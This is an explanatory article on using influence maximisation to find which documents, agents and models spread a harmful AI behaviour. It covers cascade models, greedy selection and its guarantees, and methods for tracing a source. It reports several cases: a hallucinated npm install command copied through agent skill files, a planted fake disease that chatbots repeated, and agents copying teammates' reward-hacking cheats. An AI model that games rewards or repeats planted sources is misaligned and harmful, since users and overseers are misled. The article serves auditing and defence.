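# Influence maximisation as a way to find which data sources and AI agents spread a harmful behaviour

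## The question, and the model of spread it borrows

Influence maximisation is the problem of picking a few nodes of a network so that whatever starts at those nodes spreads as far as possible. It comes from marketing research of the early 2000s, where the nodes were customers and what spread was a purchase. Computer scientists have since built a large theory around it, including a simple algorithm that provably reaches at least about 63% of the best possible spread.

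AI systems form networks too. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and AI agents work from one another's messages and code, so a fault in one place can turn up in many others. Someone tracing such a fault to its source can rarely check everything, and influence maximisation might offer a principled way to choose what to check first.

### A made-up package in 237 repositories

On January 14, 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered a package called react-codeshift on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download code. Nobody had published a package by that name before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it, as Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*.

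A language model had made up the name, apparently by blending two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced all the copies to a single change made in one repository on October 17, 2025. It added 47 machine-written "skills", instruction files that agents load and follow, and at least two of them contained the bad command. About a hundred of the other repositories were straight copies that kept the file in the same place. One user had pasted it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. After Eriksen registered the name, the empty package kept getting one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen interprets as agents trying to run the command. No harm came of it, but an attacker who had registered the name first could have put anything in the package.

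Suppose an auditor had time to open only five of those repositories. The choice is easy in this case, because the invented name is a rare string that a search will find and GitHub records which repositories are copies of which. Most failures are harder to trace. A false claim can still spread when it is paraphrased, and an agent that learns a way of cheating from another agent can write its own code for it. The auditor may then have little more than a map of which systems read which and some idea of how readily the fault passes from one to the next, which are the two inputs that influence maximisation needs.

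### Models, agents and the four kinds of node

The plain-language glossary in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) defines a language model as software that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a more specific set of examples. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a general model on radiology images (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning on the outputs of another, usually stronger model is called distillation.

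An AI agent is a language model that can act by using tools, such as those for reading files, running code and browsing the web. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents act with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents. One model can run thousands of agents at once, all with the same weights but each with its own context, meaning the text available to it while it works.

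A node is anything that can show the behaviour, and a directed edge from one node to another means that the first node's output can reach the second. A node activates when it starts to show the behaviour. Four kinds of node matter for AI systems, and edges can connect nodes of the same kind or of different kinds.

| Node | An edge leads out of it when | It activates when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document | a developer trains a model on it, or an agent or a person reads it | someone writes or edits it so that it contains the behaviour |
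| User | the user's posts, ratings or conversations reach other people, agents or a model's training data | the user starts to write, copy or reward the behaviour |
| Deployed agent | its output enters another agent's context, or a file that others read | it relies on the behaviour in its own work |
| Model | a developer trains another model on its outputs, or an agent runs on it | it shows the behaviour more often than some chosen cut-off |

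In one demonstration of the document case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania in early 2024 and planted it in two blog posts and two deliberately absurd preprints (research reports that no journal has reviewed). By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all describing it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, and some scientists had cited the preprints in their own work. The chatbots may have encountered the documents in training or through a web search while answering, which would be two different edges in a graph. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström had not expected the preprints to get through at all,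 so even the person who planted the sources misjudged how far some of them would spread.

Users are also nodes, though they are easy to overlook. The person who pasted the react-codeshift file into 30 repositories was one, whether or not they ever ran the command. Users can also influence each other less visibly, through the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how companies gather user feedback after release and often fine-tune their models further to fix the problems it reveals. One user's ratings can therefore affect what other users later see.

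For agents, *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines both the edges and what counts as adopting an error. It draws an edge from agent j to agent i when j's output is part of the context from which i writes its next output. Agent i has adopted an error only if its output asserts the error, or if its conclusion would no longer hold if the error were removed from its context. An agent that mentions the error in order to reject it doesn't count. These definitions carry over fairly well to bad conduct. In the experiments of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and many copied the cheats they found there. An agent in that setting activates when it submits a cheat of its own. Only its context has changed, since its weights stay fixed.

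In models, the change is in the weights and can outlast any one conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that one reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, had favoured such metaphors during training. It also found many goblin examples in the fine-tuning data of the later GPT-5.5, and described a feedback loop in which outputs with the habit become training examples that strengthen it. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, so it was above zero before. The models of spread below allow only active and inactive nodes, so an auditor has to decide what rate counts as active, which is why the table has a cut-off for models.

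### The independent cascade model

The model of spread that matters most here is the independent cascade model. It takes a directed graph and, for each edge from a node v to a node w, a transmission probability p(v,w), the chance that an attempt along that edge succeeds. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, define the process in steps:

1. At the start, the nodes of a chosen seed set S are active and all others are inactive.
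2. When a node v becomes active, it gets a single chance to activate each neighbour w that is still inactive. The attempt succeeds with probability p(v,w), whatever has happened before.
3. If the attempt succeeds, w is active from the next step and gets its own chances. If it fails, v never tries w again.
4. The process stops when no further activations are possible.

The expected spread of a seed set S, written σ(S), is the average number of nodes active at the end, including the seeds. Influence maximisation is the problem of finding the set of k nodes with the largest σ, where k is a given budget.

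Take the smallest interesting case, a chain of three nodes. A is a document with a bad instruction in it, B is an agent that reads A, and C is a second agent that reads only B's output. Both edges have transmission probability 0.5, and the seed set is A alone. A is active for certain, so it contributes 1. B activates if the first attempt succeeds, which adds 0.5. C activates only if both attempts succeed, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Therefore

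σ({A}) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

Counting outcomes gives the same answer. Half the time the first attempt fails and only one node is active. A quarter of the time the process stops at B, with two nodes active, and in the remaining quarter it reaches all three. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75.

Starting from B gives an expected spread of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, since nothing flows back to A, and starting from C gives 1. With a budget of one node, the best choice is A. With a budget of two, {A, B} and {A, C} tie at an expected spread of 2.5, while {B, C} has 2.

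In a chain, each node can be influenced by at most one neighbour. Real graphs are denser, so a node may have several active neighbours. Call each contact between an inactive node and the behaviour of an active one an exposure. The exposures are independent, meaning each has the same chance of success as it would have alone. If a node has two active neighbours and each exposure succeeds with probability 0.5, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the node activates with probability 0.75. A third such neighbour raises this to 0.875. The increases shrink because an extra exposure only makes a difference when all the others fail.

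The linear threshold model combines the influence of several neighbours differently. Each edge into a node has a weight, and the weights into any one node add up to at most 1. Each node also has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and it activates once the total weight of its active neighbours reaches that threshold. The threshold is random because an observer doesn't know how easily the node activates. On the three-node chain with weights of 0.5, the expected number of active nodes is again 1.75, so nobody could distinguish the two models using data from chains. But a node with two active neighbours of weight 0.5 each is now certain to activate, whereas its probability of activating was 0.75 under the independent cascade model.

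Researchers who study AI agents already use this vocabulary, with some changes. Xie and colleagues base their model of errors on the independent cascade, but let every active agent make a new attempt in each round of conversation and add a decay rate at which agents drop an error. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which agents, all running one small open model, decide whether to share a social media post. A randomly chosen fraction of the agents, called "seed agents", shares it first, and the cascade runs until a round adds no new sharers. Influence maximisation would choose the seed agents to maximise the expected number of sharers instead of drawing them at random.

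### From customers to sources of failure

Influence maximisation began as a marketing question. In 2001 Domingos and Richardson argued in *Mining the Network Value of Customers* that companies undervalue some customers by counting only what each will buy. They proposed also counting a customer's network value, which is the expected profit from other people whom the customer influences to buy, directly or through a chain of others. Marketing to a customer may therefore be worthwhile even if it costs more than the customer will ever spend.

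Domingos and Richardson tested their model on data from a film recommendation site with 2.8 million ratings by 72,916 users. On such a site, one user influences another when the first user's ratings change what the system recommends to the second. So in the first network studied in this literature, people already affected one another through a machine that learned from them. Domingos and Richardson liked this network because they knew the mechanism of influence, which was the recommendation algorithm.

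Their model described the final state of the whole market at once. In 2003, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos replaced it with the step-by-step models above and a fixed budget of k nodes. Most later researchers have studied the problem in this form. In the journal version of their paper, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) also list work on harmful spread, such as that of rumours and computer viruses, where the aim is to keep a cascade small.

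A marketer chooses seeds to cause a spread, but an auditor is dealing with a spread that nobody wanted, from seeds that somebody else chose or that arose by accident. The auditor hopes that the nodes a marketer would have picked are the ones worth inspecting. To find them, the auditor draws a graph of documents, users, agents and models, assigns a transmission probability to each edge, runs the algorithm with k set to the number of sources they can inspect, and inspects the sources it selects. The argument for this procedure depends on five premises.

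1. The behaviour passes along edges. A node that activates does so because an active node's output reached it. If two agents cheat only because they run on the same model, an edge between them explains nothing.
2. Exposures act independently. Two contacts with a cheat do exactly what the formula for two separate attempts predicts, whoever they come from and in whatever order.
3. The behaviour and the active state stay fixed. What reaches the third node of a chain is the same behaviour that left the first, and a node that has activated remains active.
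4. An auditor can know the graph and its probabilities, or at least estimate them closely enough that errors don't change which nodes come out on top.
5. The set with the largest expected spread is the set an auditor wants. σ(S) is a statement about what would happen if the nodes in S were active at the start. The auditor's own question may be which nodes did start the failure, or which ones to remove so that it stops, and the argument assumes that the same nodes answer it.

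## How greedy selection works and what it guarantees

An auditor who can open five of the 237 repositories with the react-codeshift command has about 6 billion possible sets of five to choose from. Comparing the expected spread of every possible set quickly becomes impractical as the graph grows. Greedy selection instead builds the seed set one node at a time, always adding the node that raises the expected spread most. It can miss the best set, but under the independent cascade model, the set it chooses always has an expected spread of at least about 63% of the best possible.

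### Why finding the best set is hard

Influence maximisation is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a fast algorithm that always found the best set would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Kempe and colleagues prove this using set cover, a standard problem of that class. An instance of set cover consists of n elements, a collection of sets of those elements, and a number k. The question is whether some k of the sets together contain every element. Three steps turn it into a question about spread:

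1. Create one node for each set and one node for each element.
2. Draw an edge from each set's node to the node of every element in that set, with transmission probability 1.
3. Ask whether any k seeds have an expected spread of n + k.

No edge leads into a set's node, so a set's node is active only if it is one of the k seeds. With n element nodes, the number of active nodes can reach n + k only if all k seeds are set nodes and together they activate every element, which happens exactly when their k sets cover all n elements. Anyone who could always find the best seeds could therefore also solve set cover.

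The sets could be documents, and the elements could be agents that copy whatever they read. This graph has only two layers and no randomness, so the problem is hard only because documents share some readers. Finding the best seed set is NP-hard even on trees, as Požar notes in *Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (2026).

Getting close to the best set can be hard too. In the journal version of their paper, Kempe and colleagues make n copies of each element's node, so that the seeds count for almost nothing in the total. They conclude that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) of the best spread on every directed graph, unless P = NP, which would mean that all those other problems have fast algorithms too. According to Seddighin's *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026), Khanna and Lucier have beaten this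 figure for undirected graphs. That is little help here, because influence usually runs one way when an agent reads a document without changing it.

### Greedy selection on a small graph

The marginal gain of a node v, given a seed set S, is σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S), the increase in expected spread from adding v to S. Greedy selection starts with the empty set, adds the node with the largest marginal gain, recomputes the gains, and repeats until it has k nodes.

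Suppose a, b and c are documents and nodes 1 to 6 are agents. Agents 1 to 4 read a, agents 1 to 3 read b, and agents 5 and 6 read c. Every edge has transmission probability 0.5, and the auditor can inspect two nodes. An obvious rule is to pick the nodes with the highest degree, here the number of outgoing edges, which gives {a, b}. The two documents contribute 2 to the expected spread, agents 1 to 3 contribute 0.75 each because they read both, and agent 4 contributes 0.5, so σ({a, b}) = 2 + 2.25 + 0.5 = 4.75.

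Greedy selection also starts with a, but then it looks at what each remaining node would add.

| Candidate | Marginal gain as first seed | Marginal gain after a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3 | already chosen |
| b | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| each of agents 1 to 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| each of agents 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 |

After greedy selection chooses a, adding document b would activate b itself and raise the activation probability of three agents from 0.5 to 0.75, for a gain of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. Adding document c would activate c itself and give two more agents an activation probability of 0.5 each, for a gain of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Greedy selection therefore returns {a, c}, which is the best pair on this graph, with σ({a, c}) = 5.

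Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. Suppose instead that every attempt succeeds, that document x reaches agents 1 to 4, that y reaches agents 1, 2 and 5, and that z reaches agents 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection picks x first because it activates the most nodes by itself, five including x. Adding y or z then activates only two more, for a total of 7. But y and z together activate all six agents, for a total of 8.

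### Why marginal gains never grow

The 63% guarantee depends on a property of σ called submodularity, which means diminishing returns. A function is submodular if a node never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it:

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T), whenever S is contained in T and v is outside T.

In the first example, b adds 2.5 to the empty set but only 1.75 to {a}. Cascades can branch, merge and run in loops, so it isn't obvious that these diminishing returns hold on every graph, but Kempe and colleagues prove that they do by looking at the same process in a different way.

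Each attempt to transmit along an edge amounts to flipping a coin that comes up heads with that edge's transmission probability. The timing of the flip doesn't change the odds of any outcome, so we can flip one coin for every edge at the start. We call an edge live if its coin came up heads and blocked otherwise.

After the coin flips, reachability alone determines the spread. A node ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to it from some seed, so the order of the activation attempts doesn't affect which nodes end up active.

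**Reachability is a coverage function.** Let X be one full set of coin results, and let R(v,X) be the set of nodes that v can reach along live edges, including v itself. The number of active nodes, σ_X(S), is the size of the union of the sets R(s,X) over all seeds s in S. Adding v to S adds the nodes of R(v,X) that are not already in this union. If T contains S, then the union for T contains the union for S, so v adds at most as many nodes to T's union as to S's. Therefore σ_X is submodular.

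The expected spread σ(S) is the average of σ_X(S) over all coin results X, weighted by their probabilities. The inequality holds for every X, and taking a sum with non-negative weights preserves it, so σ is also submodular.

The first example has nine edges, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible coin results. In one of them, the live edges run from a to 1 and 2, from b to 2 and 3, and from c to 5. Then a reaches {a, 1, 2} and b reaches {b, 2, 3}. Choosing b alone would activate three nodes, but choosing it after a adds only b and 3, because a already reaches agent 2. Document c adds two nodes, c and 5, whether or not a is chosen first.

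The first step needs the second premise, that exposures act independently. If an agent adopts a cheat only after seeing it from two others, independent coin flips on each edge cannot reproduce its behaviour, and the guarantee can fail. The proof does extend beyond the independent cascade model to the linear threshold model. There, each node picks at most one incoming edge to be live, with probability equal to that edge's weight, and the remaining steps are unchanged. Kempe and colleagues also cover an "Only-Listen-Once" model, in which the first active neighbour that tries to activate a node succeeds with some fixed probability, and the node ignores all later attempts. An agent that decides only once whether to trust a claim might behave like this.

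Two more extensions are useful for audits. Delays don't change the final set of active nodes, so it doesn't matter if some agents read their inputs within seconds and others days later. The auditor can also weight each node by the harm its activation would do and maximise the expected total weight. The proof still holds because it doesn't require each node to count for exactly 1.

### The 63% bound, line by line

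Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the bound in 1978 for any submodular function that is never negative and never falls when the set grows. Expected spread meets all three conditions. The proof below follows the version in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026).

Let S* be a set of k nodes with the largest possible expected spread, and let OPT = σ(S*) be that spread. Let S_t be the greedy set after t picks, so S_0 is empty.

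1. OPT ≤ σ(S_t ∪ S*), because adding nodes never lowers the expected spread.
2. Now start from S_t and add the nodes of S* one at a time. By submodularity, each of them adds at most what it would have added to S_t directly.
3. The next greedy pick has the largest marginal gain of all, so none of those nodes adds more than σ(S_{t+1}) − σ(S_t). There are at most k of them, which gives OPT − σ(S_t) ≤ k × (σ(S_{t+1}) − σ(S_t)).
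4. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap: OPT − σ(S_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − 1/k) × (OPT − σ(S_t)).
5. The gap starts at OPT, since an empty seed set activates nothing. After k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT.
6. For every number x, 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). Putting x = 1/k gives (1 − 1/k)^k ≤ 1/e, or about 0.368.

Hence σ(S_k) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × OPT, about 63% of the best possible spread.

Line 5 gives a stronger guarantee for small budgets. Greedy selection is optimal when k = 1, reaches at least 75% of the optimum when k = 2, and reaches at least 67% when k = 5. The pair it found in the example with x, y and z reaches 87.5% of the optimum.

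In that example, the only best pair is {y, z}, but greedy selection starts with x. The guarantee only compares the chosen set's spread with the largest possible spread, so an auditor's set can meet it easily and still leave out a node that belongs to the best set. The guarantee also assumes the transmission probabilities are correct, and errors in them can change which set is best.

Many graphs allow a better guarantee than 63%. A refinement by Conforti and Cornuéjols uses the curvature of the function, which measures how much the candidates overlap. Each candidate has a ratio, which is what it adds after all the others divided by what it adds alone. The curvature c is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios, and greedy selection reaches at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the optimum. In the first example, if documents a, b and c are the only candidates, b has the smallest ratio, 0.7, because it adds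 1.75 after the others and 2.5 alone. The curvature is therefore 0.3, and the guarantee rises to 86%.

The refinement helps less when every node is a candidate. The last node added can then increase the spread by at most 1, by activating itself, because all the others are already active. If some node has an expected spread of 10 by itself, the curvature is at least 0.9 and the improved guarantee is at most 66%. So the refinement barely improves the guarantee in networks with large cascades, unless the auditor can narrow down the candidates first.

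### Tests on a network of physicists

Kempe and colleagues tested greedy selection on a graph of physicists, built from all the high-energy physics theory papers on a public preprint server. Two physicists shared one edge for each paper they had written together. The graph had 10,748 nodes, with edges between about 53,000 pairs.

Nobody had measured how readily ideas pass between these physicists, so the researchers assumed simple values. In the independent cascade model, they gave every edge a transmission probability of 1% in some runs and 10% in others. A physicist had one chance to influence a co-author for each paper they had written together, so five joint papers at 10% gave a total probability of about 41%. The researchers also ran the linear threshold model and a "weighted cascade", in which the probability of each edge into a node is 1 divided by that node's degree. They estimated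 σ for each seed set from 10,000 simulations, after finding that 300,000 or more gave estimates of comparable quality. They chose seed sets of 1 to 30 physicists.

"Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network" compared greedy selection with picking nodes by degree, by distance centrality (the shortest average distance to all other nodes) and at random. In the linear threshold model, greedy selection beat degree by about 18% and distance centrality by over 40%, and random choice did badly. Results in the weighted cascade model were very similar, with spreads about 25% smaller.

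At a transmission probability of 1%, cascades were short, and each seed activated only about three other nodes on average. Choosing seeds at random did noticeably better than in the first two models because there was a weaker network effect to exploit.

The most interesting runs for an auditor are those at 10%, where one well-chosen seed activated almost 25% of the network. Picking by degree or distance centrality reached about 2,415 active nodes almost at once, but the number barely increased after that because the other prominent physicists were very likely to activate anyway. With more than 12 seeds, even random choice did better than both. Greedy selection kept finding nodes in parts of the network that the earlier seeds rarely reached. Documents a and b have the same problem on a small scale, since a reaches most of what b reaches.

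These results are good evidence that overlap matters and that popularity is a poor guide to it. They are weaker evidence about real influence, because the researchers scored every seed set with the same model and probabilities that greedy selection had used to choose its own, while the other rules used only the graph. The researchers also couldn't compute the optimum on a graph of this size, so the experiments don't show how far greedy selection exceeded the guaranteed 63% of it.

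### The cost of computing the spread

Greedy selection needs the value of σ for many sets, and computing even one value exactly can take a huge amount of computation. The live-edge argument suggests averaging over all the coin results, but m edges have 2^m possible results, and no known shortcut works on every graph. Computing σ exactly is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem such as set cover, where even finding one solution may be infeasible.

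Computing σ exactly is easier on graphs that resemble trees, meaning that a few nodes at a time are enough to cut them into separate pieces. For each piece, Požar's algorithm records only how likely each pattern of connections between those few nodes is, then combines the records into an exact value of σ. One further pass gives the marginal gains of all nodes. For a fixed number of seeds and a fixed degree of resemblance to a tree, the running time is linear in the number of nodes. A record of files copied from one repository to the next could well have this shape, but a group of agents that all read one another's messages does not.

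On other graphs, simulation can estimate the expected spread to any desired accuracy, and greedy selection then guarantees at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the optimum, where ε is a small error that shrinks with more simulations. But choosing even one seed among 10,748 candidates, with 10,000 simulations for each, takes about 107 million simulations if none are reused. Two ideas have greatly reduced the computation needed.

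### Lazy evaluation

Leskovec and colleagues introduced the first idea in 2007, in a paper on detecting outbreaks in networks. Their algorithm, CELF, uses submodularity a second time. Since a node's marginal gain can only fall as the seed set grows, an old value still serves as an upper limit on the current one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the marginal gain of every node for the empty set, and sort the nodes from largest to smallest.
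2. Take the node at the top as the first seed.
3. Recompute the gain of the node that is now at the top, and put it back in the list according to its new value.
4. If it is still at the top, make it the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are k seeds.

In the example with a, b and c, the list after the first pick begins with b at 2.5 and c at 2, followed by the six agents at 1. Recomputing b gives 1.75, so it drops below c. Recomputing c gives 2, so it stays at the top and becomes the second seed. The algorithm recomputes two gains instead of eight, because none of the six agents can add more than 1.

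With exact values, lazy evaluation picks the same seeds as ordinary greedy selection, apart from ties, so it keeps the guarantee. But Kempe and colleagues point out that it doesn't improve the running time in the worst case, where the algorithm has to recompute almost everything at every step. It also needs a first estimate for every node.

### Reverse reachable sets

Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, start from the other end. They compare their method to polling. Instead of simulating what each candidate would activate, they pick a node at random and find out which nodes would have activated it:

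1. Choose a target node t, with every node equally likely.
2. Search backwards from t along the edges that lead into it, then along the edges that lead into those nodes, and so on. Flip each edge's coin on meeting it and follow only the live edges.
3. Store all the nodes found, including t. This is a reverse reachable set.
4. Repeat until the searches have used up a fixed budget of steps.
5. Pick the node that appears in the most stored sets, delete those sets, and continue in the same way until there are k seeds.

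The method works because of an identity. If R is a random reverse reachable set and n is the number of nodes, then

σ(S) = n × P(R contains at least one node of S).

*Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof. For any fixed coin results, R contains a node of S exactly when S reaches t along live edges. Since t is equally likely to be any of the n nodes, the probability of this is the number of nodes S reaches, divided by n. Averaging over the coin results gives σ(S)/n.

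The small example has nine nodes. Document a belongs to the reverse reachable set if the target is a itself, or if the target is one of agents 1 to 4 and the edge from a is live. This happens with probability (1 + 4 × 0.5)/9 = 1/3. Multiplying by the number of nodes gives 9 × 1/3 = 3, which is σ({a}).

Each backward search provides information about every candidate at once, and the same stored sets are used for all k picks. The share of stored sets that a seed set touches is also a coverage function, so the 1 − 1/e bound applies to the last step. The backward search resembles tracing a failure to its origin, except that it starts from random nodes of the graph, most of which may never have failed.

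The algorithm by Borgs and colleagues runs in time of order (m + n) × k × log n / ε² on a graph with m edges. Earlier algorithms with the same guarantee needed at least order m × n × k, so on large graphs the new one is faster by roughly a factor of n, ignoring logarithms. It succeeds with probability 3/5, but it can detect a failure and start again. The budget of steps in line 4 works because large reverse reachable sets, which take long to generate, occur only when some nodes have a large spread, and a large spread takes fewer samples to estimate.

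The number of samples is hard to choose because it depends on the optimum, which is unknown. The IMM algorithm from *Influence Maximization in Near-Linear Time* (Tang, Shi and Xiao, 2015) starts with a guess of n/2 for the best spread, draws enough reverse reachable sets to test it, and runs greedy selection on them. If the estimated spread falls short, IMM halves the guess and draws more sets. A guess that passes gives a lower bound on the optimum, which IMM uses to calculate the total number of sets needed. It then draws the remaining sets and runs greedy selection a final time. IMM keeps the sets from the guessing phase, which its predecessor TIM discarded, and according to *A Survey on Influence Maximization in a Social Network* (2018) this makes it much faster.

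Reusing the sets drawn during IMM's search also left a gap in the proof. As Chen explains in *An Issue in the Martingale Analysis of the Influence Maximization Algorithm IMM* (2018), the original proof applies a result for a fixed number of sets to a procedure that decides when to stop based on the sets already drawn. The search is more likely to end early when those sets happen to make some seeds look good, so the final sample is biased. One of Chen's two proposed repairs is to draw a new collection for the final step, which takes slightly longer. Anyone relying on IMM's guarantee should check that their version includes a repair.

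The factor k remained in the running time for longer. Borgs and colleagues left it out of their original conference paper and later corrected the omission. Seddighin explains that the factor arises because greedy selection might return any of roughly n^k possible seed sets, and the estimates have to be accurate for all of them at once. Simply drawing fewer samples can ruin the result. Seddighin constructs a graph with one large cycle and many small ones, in which searches of the large cycle use so much of the budget that the algorithm discovers few of the small ones.

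In 2026 Seddighin and Zhang independently found ways to remove the factor, making the running time nearly proportional to the size of the graph for any k. Seddighin's algorithm picks seeds in phases and draws new samples in each phase from the targets that the earlier seeds don't reach. Zhang developed the other algorithm in exchanges with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. It fills a small share of the k places with random nodes, favouring those with many incoming edges. A backward search can stop when it reaches one of these nodes, because the final seed set is certain to cover that sample.

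Zhang's version fills at most εk/3 places at random. For an auditor who can open five repositories, that is less than one node, so the version offers no benefit. With ε = 0.1 and a budget of 3,000 documents to remove from a training set, it is up to 100 nodes, and avoiding a factor of 3,000 in the running time could make the calculation feasible.

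## The largest potential spreader, the actual source and the best node to remove

Even when the graph and every transmission probability are correct, the nodes with the largest expected spread are often different from the nodes where a failure began and from the nodes to fix to stop it. The fifth premise is that all three are the same.

### Three objectives

"Who spreads it most?" runs together three questions, and each has its own objective function.

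| Question | What to maximise |
| --- | --- |
| Which k nodes could spread the behaviour furthest? | σ(S), over sets S of k nodes |
| Which node started this outbreak? | q(v) × P(O given v), over single nodes v |
| Which k nodes should the auditor remove or correct? | E[σ(S) − σ₋R(S)], over sets R of k nodes |

O is what the auditor has observed, such as a list of active nodes. q(v) is the probability that v originates the behaviour, meaning that v activates without exposure. By Bayes' rule, q(v) × P(O given v) is proportional to the probability that v was the source, given O. In the removal objective, σ₋R(S) is the expected spread from S after the auditor deletes the nodes in R, and E averages over the seed sets that might start an outbreak.

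Suppose that one agent summarises 20 documents and 100 other agents read the summaries. The behaviour starts in exactly one document, each equally likely, and every attempt to pass it on succeeds. Each document has an expected spread of 1 + 1 + 100 = 102 nodes, compared with 101 for the summariser. Removing one document prevents the outbreak only one time in 20, which saves 5.1 nodes on average, while removing the summariser saves 101 nodes every time. The summariser is therefore by far the best node to remove, although it is neither the source nor the node with the largest expected spread.

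The removal objective compares two runs from the beginning, one with the node and one without it. Active nodes stay active under the independent cascade model, so deleting the source after a cascade has ended changes nothing. The auditor then has to correct the active nodes, and removing the source only helps against the next outbreak.

### Two documents with the same readers

Suppose documents x and y both contain a bad instruction, the same ten agents read both, and each document passes the behaviour to every agent that reads it. Then σ({x}) = σ({y}) = 11, so each document looks like a major spreader. But removing only one of them saves none of the agents, because the other still reaches all ten.

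Greedy selection takes one of the two, say x, which leaves y with a marginal gain of only 1, for y itself. Any document outside the group with a nonzero chance of reaching a new agent now ranks ahead of y, so greedy selection will pass over y even though it is as much a source of the behaviour as x. If only y had contained the instruction, greedy selection could still have returned x, since the two tie. The greedy set can therefore omit actual sources and include documents that are not sources.

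This example also shows that the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to removal. Deleting y saves one node if x is still there and 11 if x has already been removed, but submodularity requires that the gain from deleting a node never grow as others are removed. Suppose there is a third bad document, z, with two readers of its own, and the auditor can remove two documents. A greedy rule removes z first, which saves three nodes, and then x or y, which saves one more. Removing x and y together would have saved 12. If x and y shared a thousand readers instead of ten, the greedy rule would still save four nodes and the best pair would save 1,002, so the greedy rule can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the optimum.

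### Weighting by the chance of originating the behaviour

Expected spread assumes that the seeds are active. A well-connected agent that never fails is harmless, however large its σ. If outbreaks start at one node at a time, the expected damage that v starts is

q(v) × σ({v}).

Suppose a coordinating agent starts a fault only once in 100,000 tasks, but each fault spreads to 200 nodes on average. A minor agent starts a fault once in 100 tasks, and each spreads to 5 nodes on average. The coordinator then causes an average of 200/100,000 = 0.002 activations per task, and the minor agent causes 5/100 = 0.05, which is 25 times as many.

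An auditor could estimate q(v) by running each agent on inputs known to be clean and counting the failures, but this works poorly for rare failures. An agent with no failures in 300 clean runs could still have a failure rate of about 1%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. For the coordinator, a 1% rate would mean 2 activations per task, far more than the minor agent causes. So the nodes with the largest σ need the most testing before anyone can call them harmless.

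The weighted score still doesn't identify the best node to remove. The summariser above has q = 0 and scores zero, because the score includes the outbreaks a node starts but not those it passes on.

### Rumour centrality

*Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2009) gives the best-known mathematical treatment of the source question. In its model, one node starts a rumour, which crosses each edge after a random delay. The delays are independent and have the same distribution on every edge, and no node ever loses the rumour. An observer later sees which nodes have the rumour, but not when each received it, and initially considers them all equally likely to be the source.

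For each candidate source v, the observer counts the orders in which the rumour could have reached the observed nodes from v, given that each node must come after the neighbour that passed it the rumour. This count is the rumour centrality of v, written R(v).

The count gives the most probable source if the network is a regular tree, which has no loops and the same number of neighbours, d, at every node. Once k nodes have the rumour, dk − 2(k − 1) of their neighbours do not, whichever nodes those are, and each of these neighbours is equally likely to be next. Every possible order in which the nodes heard the rumour therefore has the same probability, so the candidate with the most possible orders is the most likely source.

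Nobody has to list the orders. If N nodes have the rumour, and T_u is the size of u's branch (u itself and every node that the rumour can reach only through u), then

R(v) = N! / (the product of T_u over all N nodes).

Suppose the rumour has reached five nodes. Node 1 is connected to nodes 2 and 3, and node 2 is also connected to nodes 4 and 5. If the rumour started at node 1, the branch sizes are 5 for node 1, 3 for node 2 and 1 for each of the others, so R(1) = 120/15 = 8. If it started at node 2, they are 5 for node 2, 2 for node 1 and 1 for each of the others, so R(2) = 120/10 = 12. Similarly, R(3) = 2 and R(4) = R(5) = 3. The five values add up to 28, so on a regular tree node 2 is the source with probability 12/28, or about 43%.

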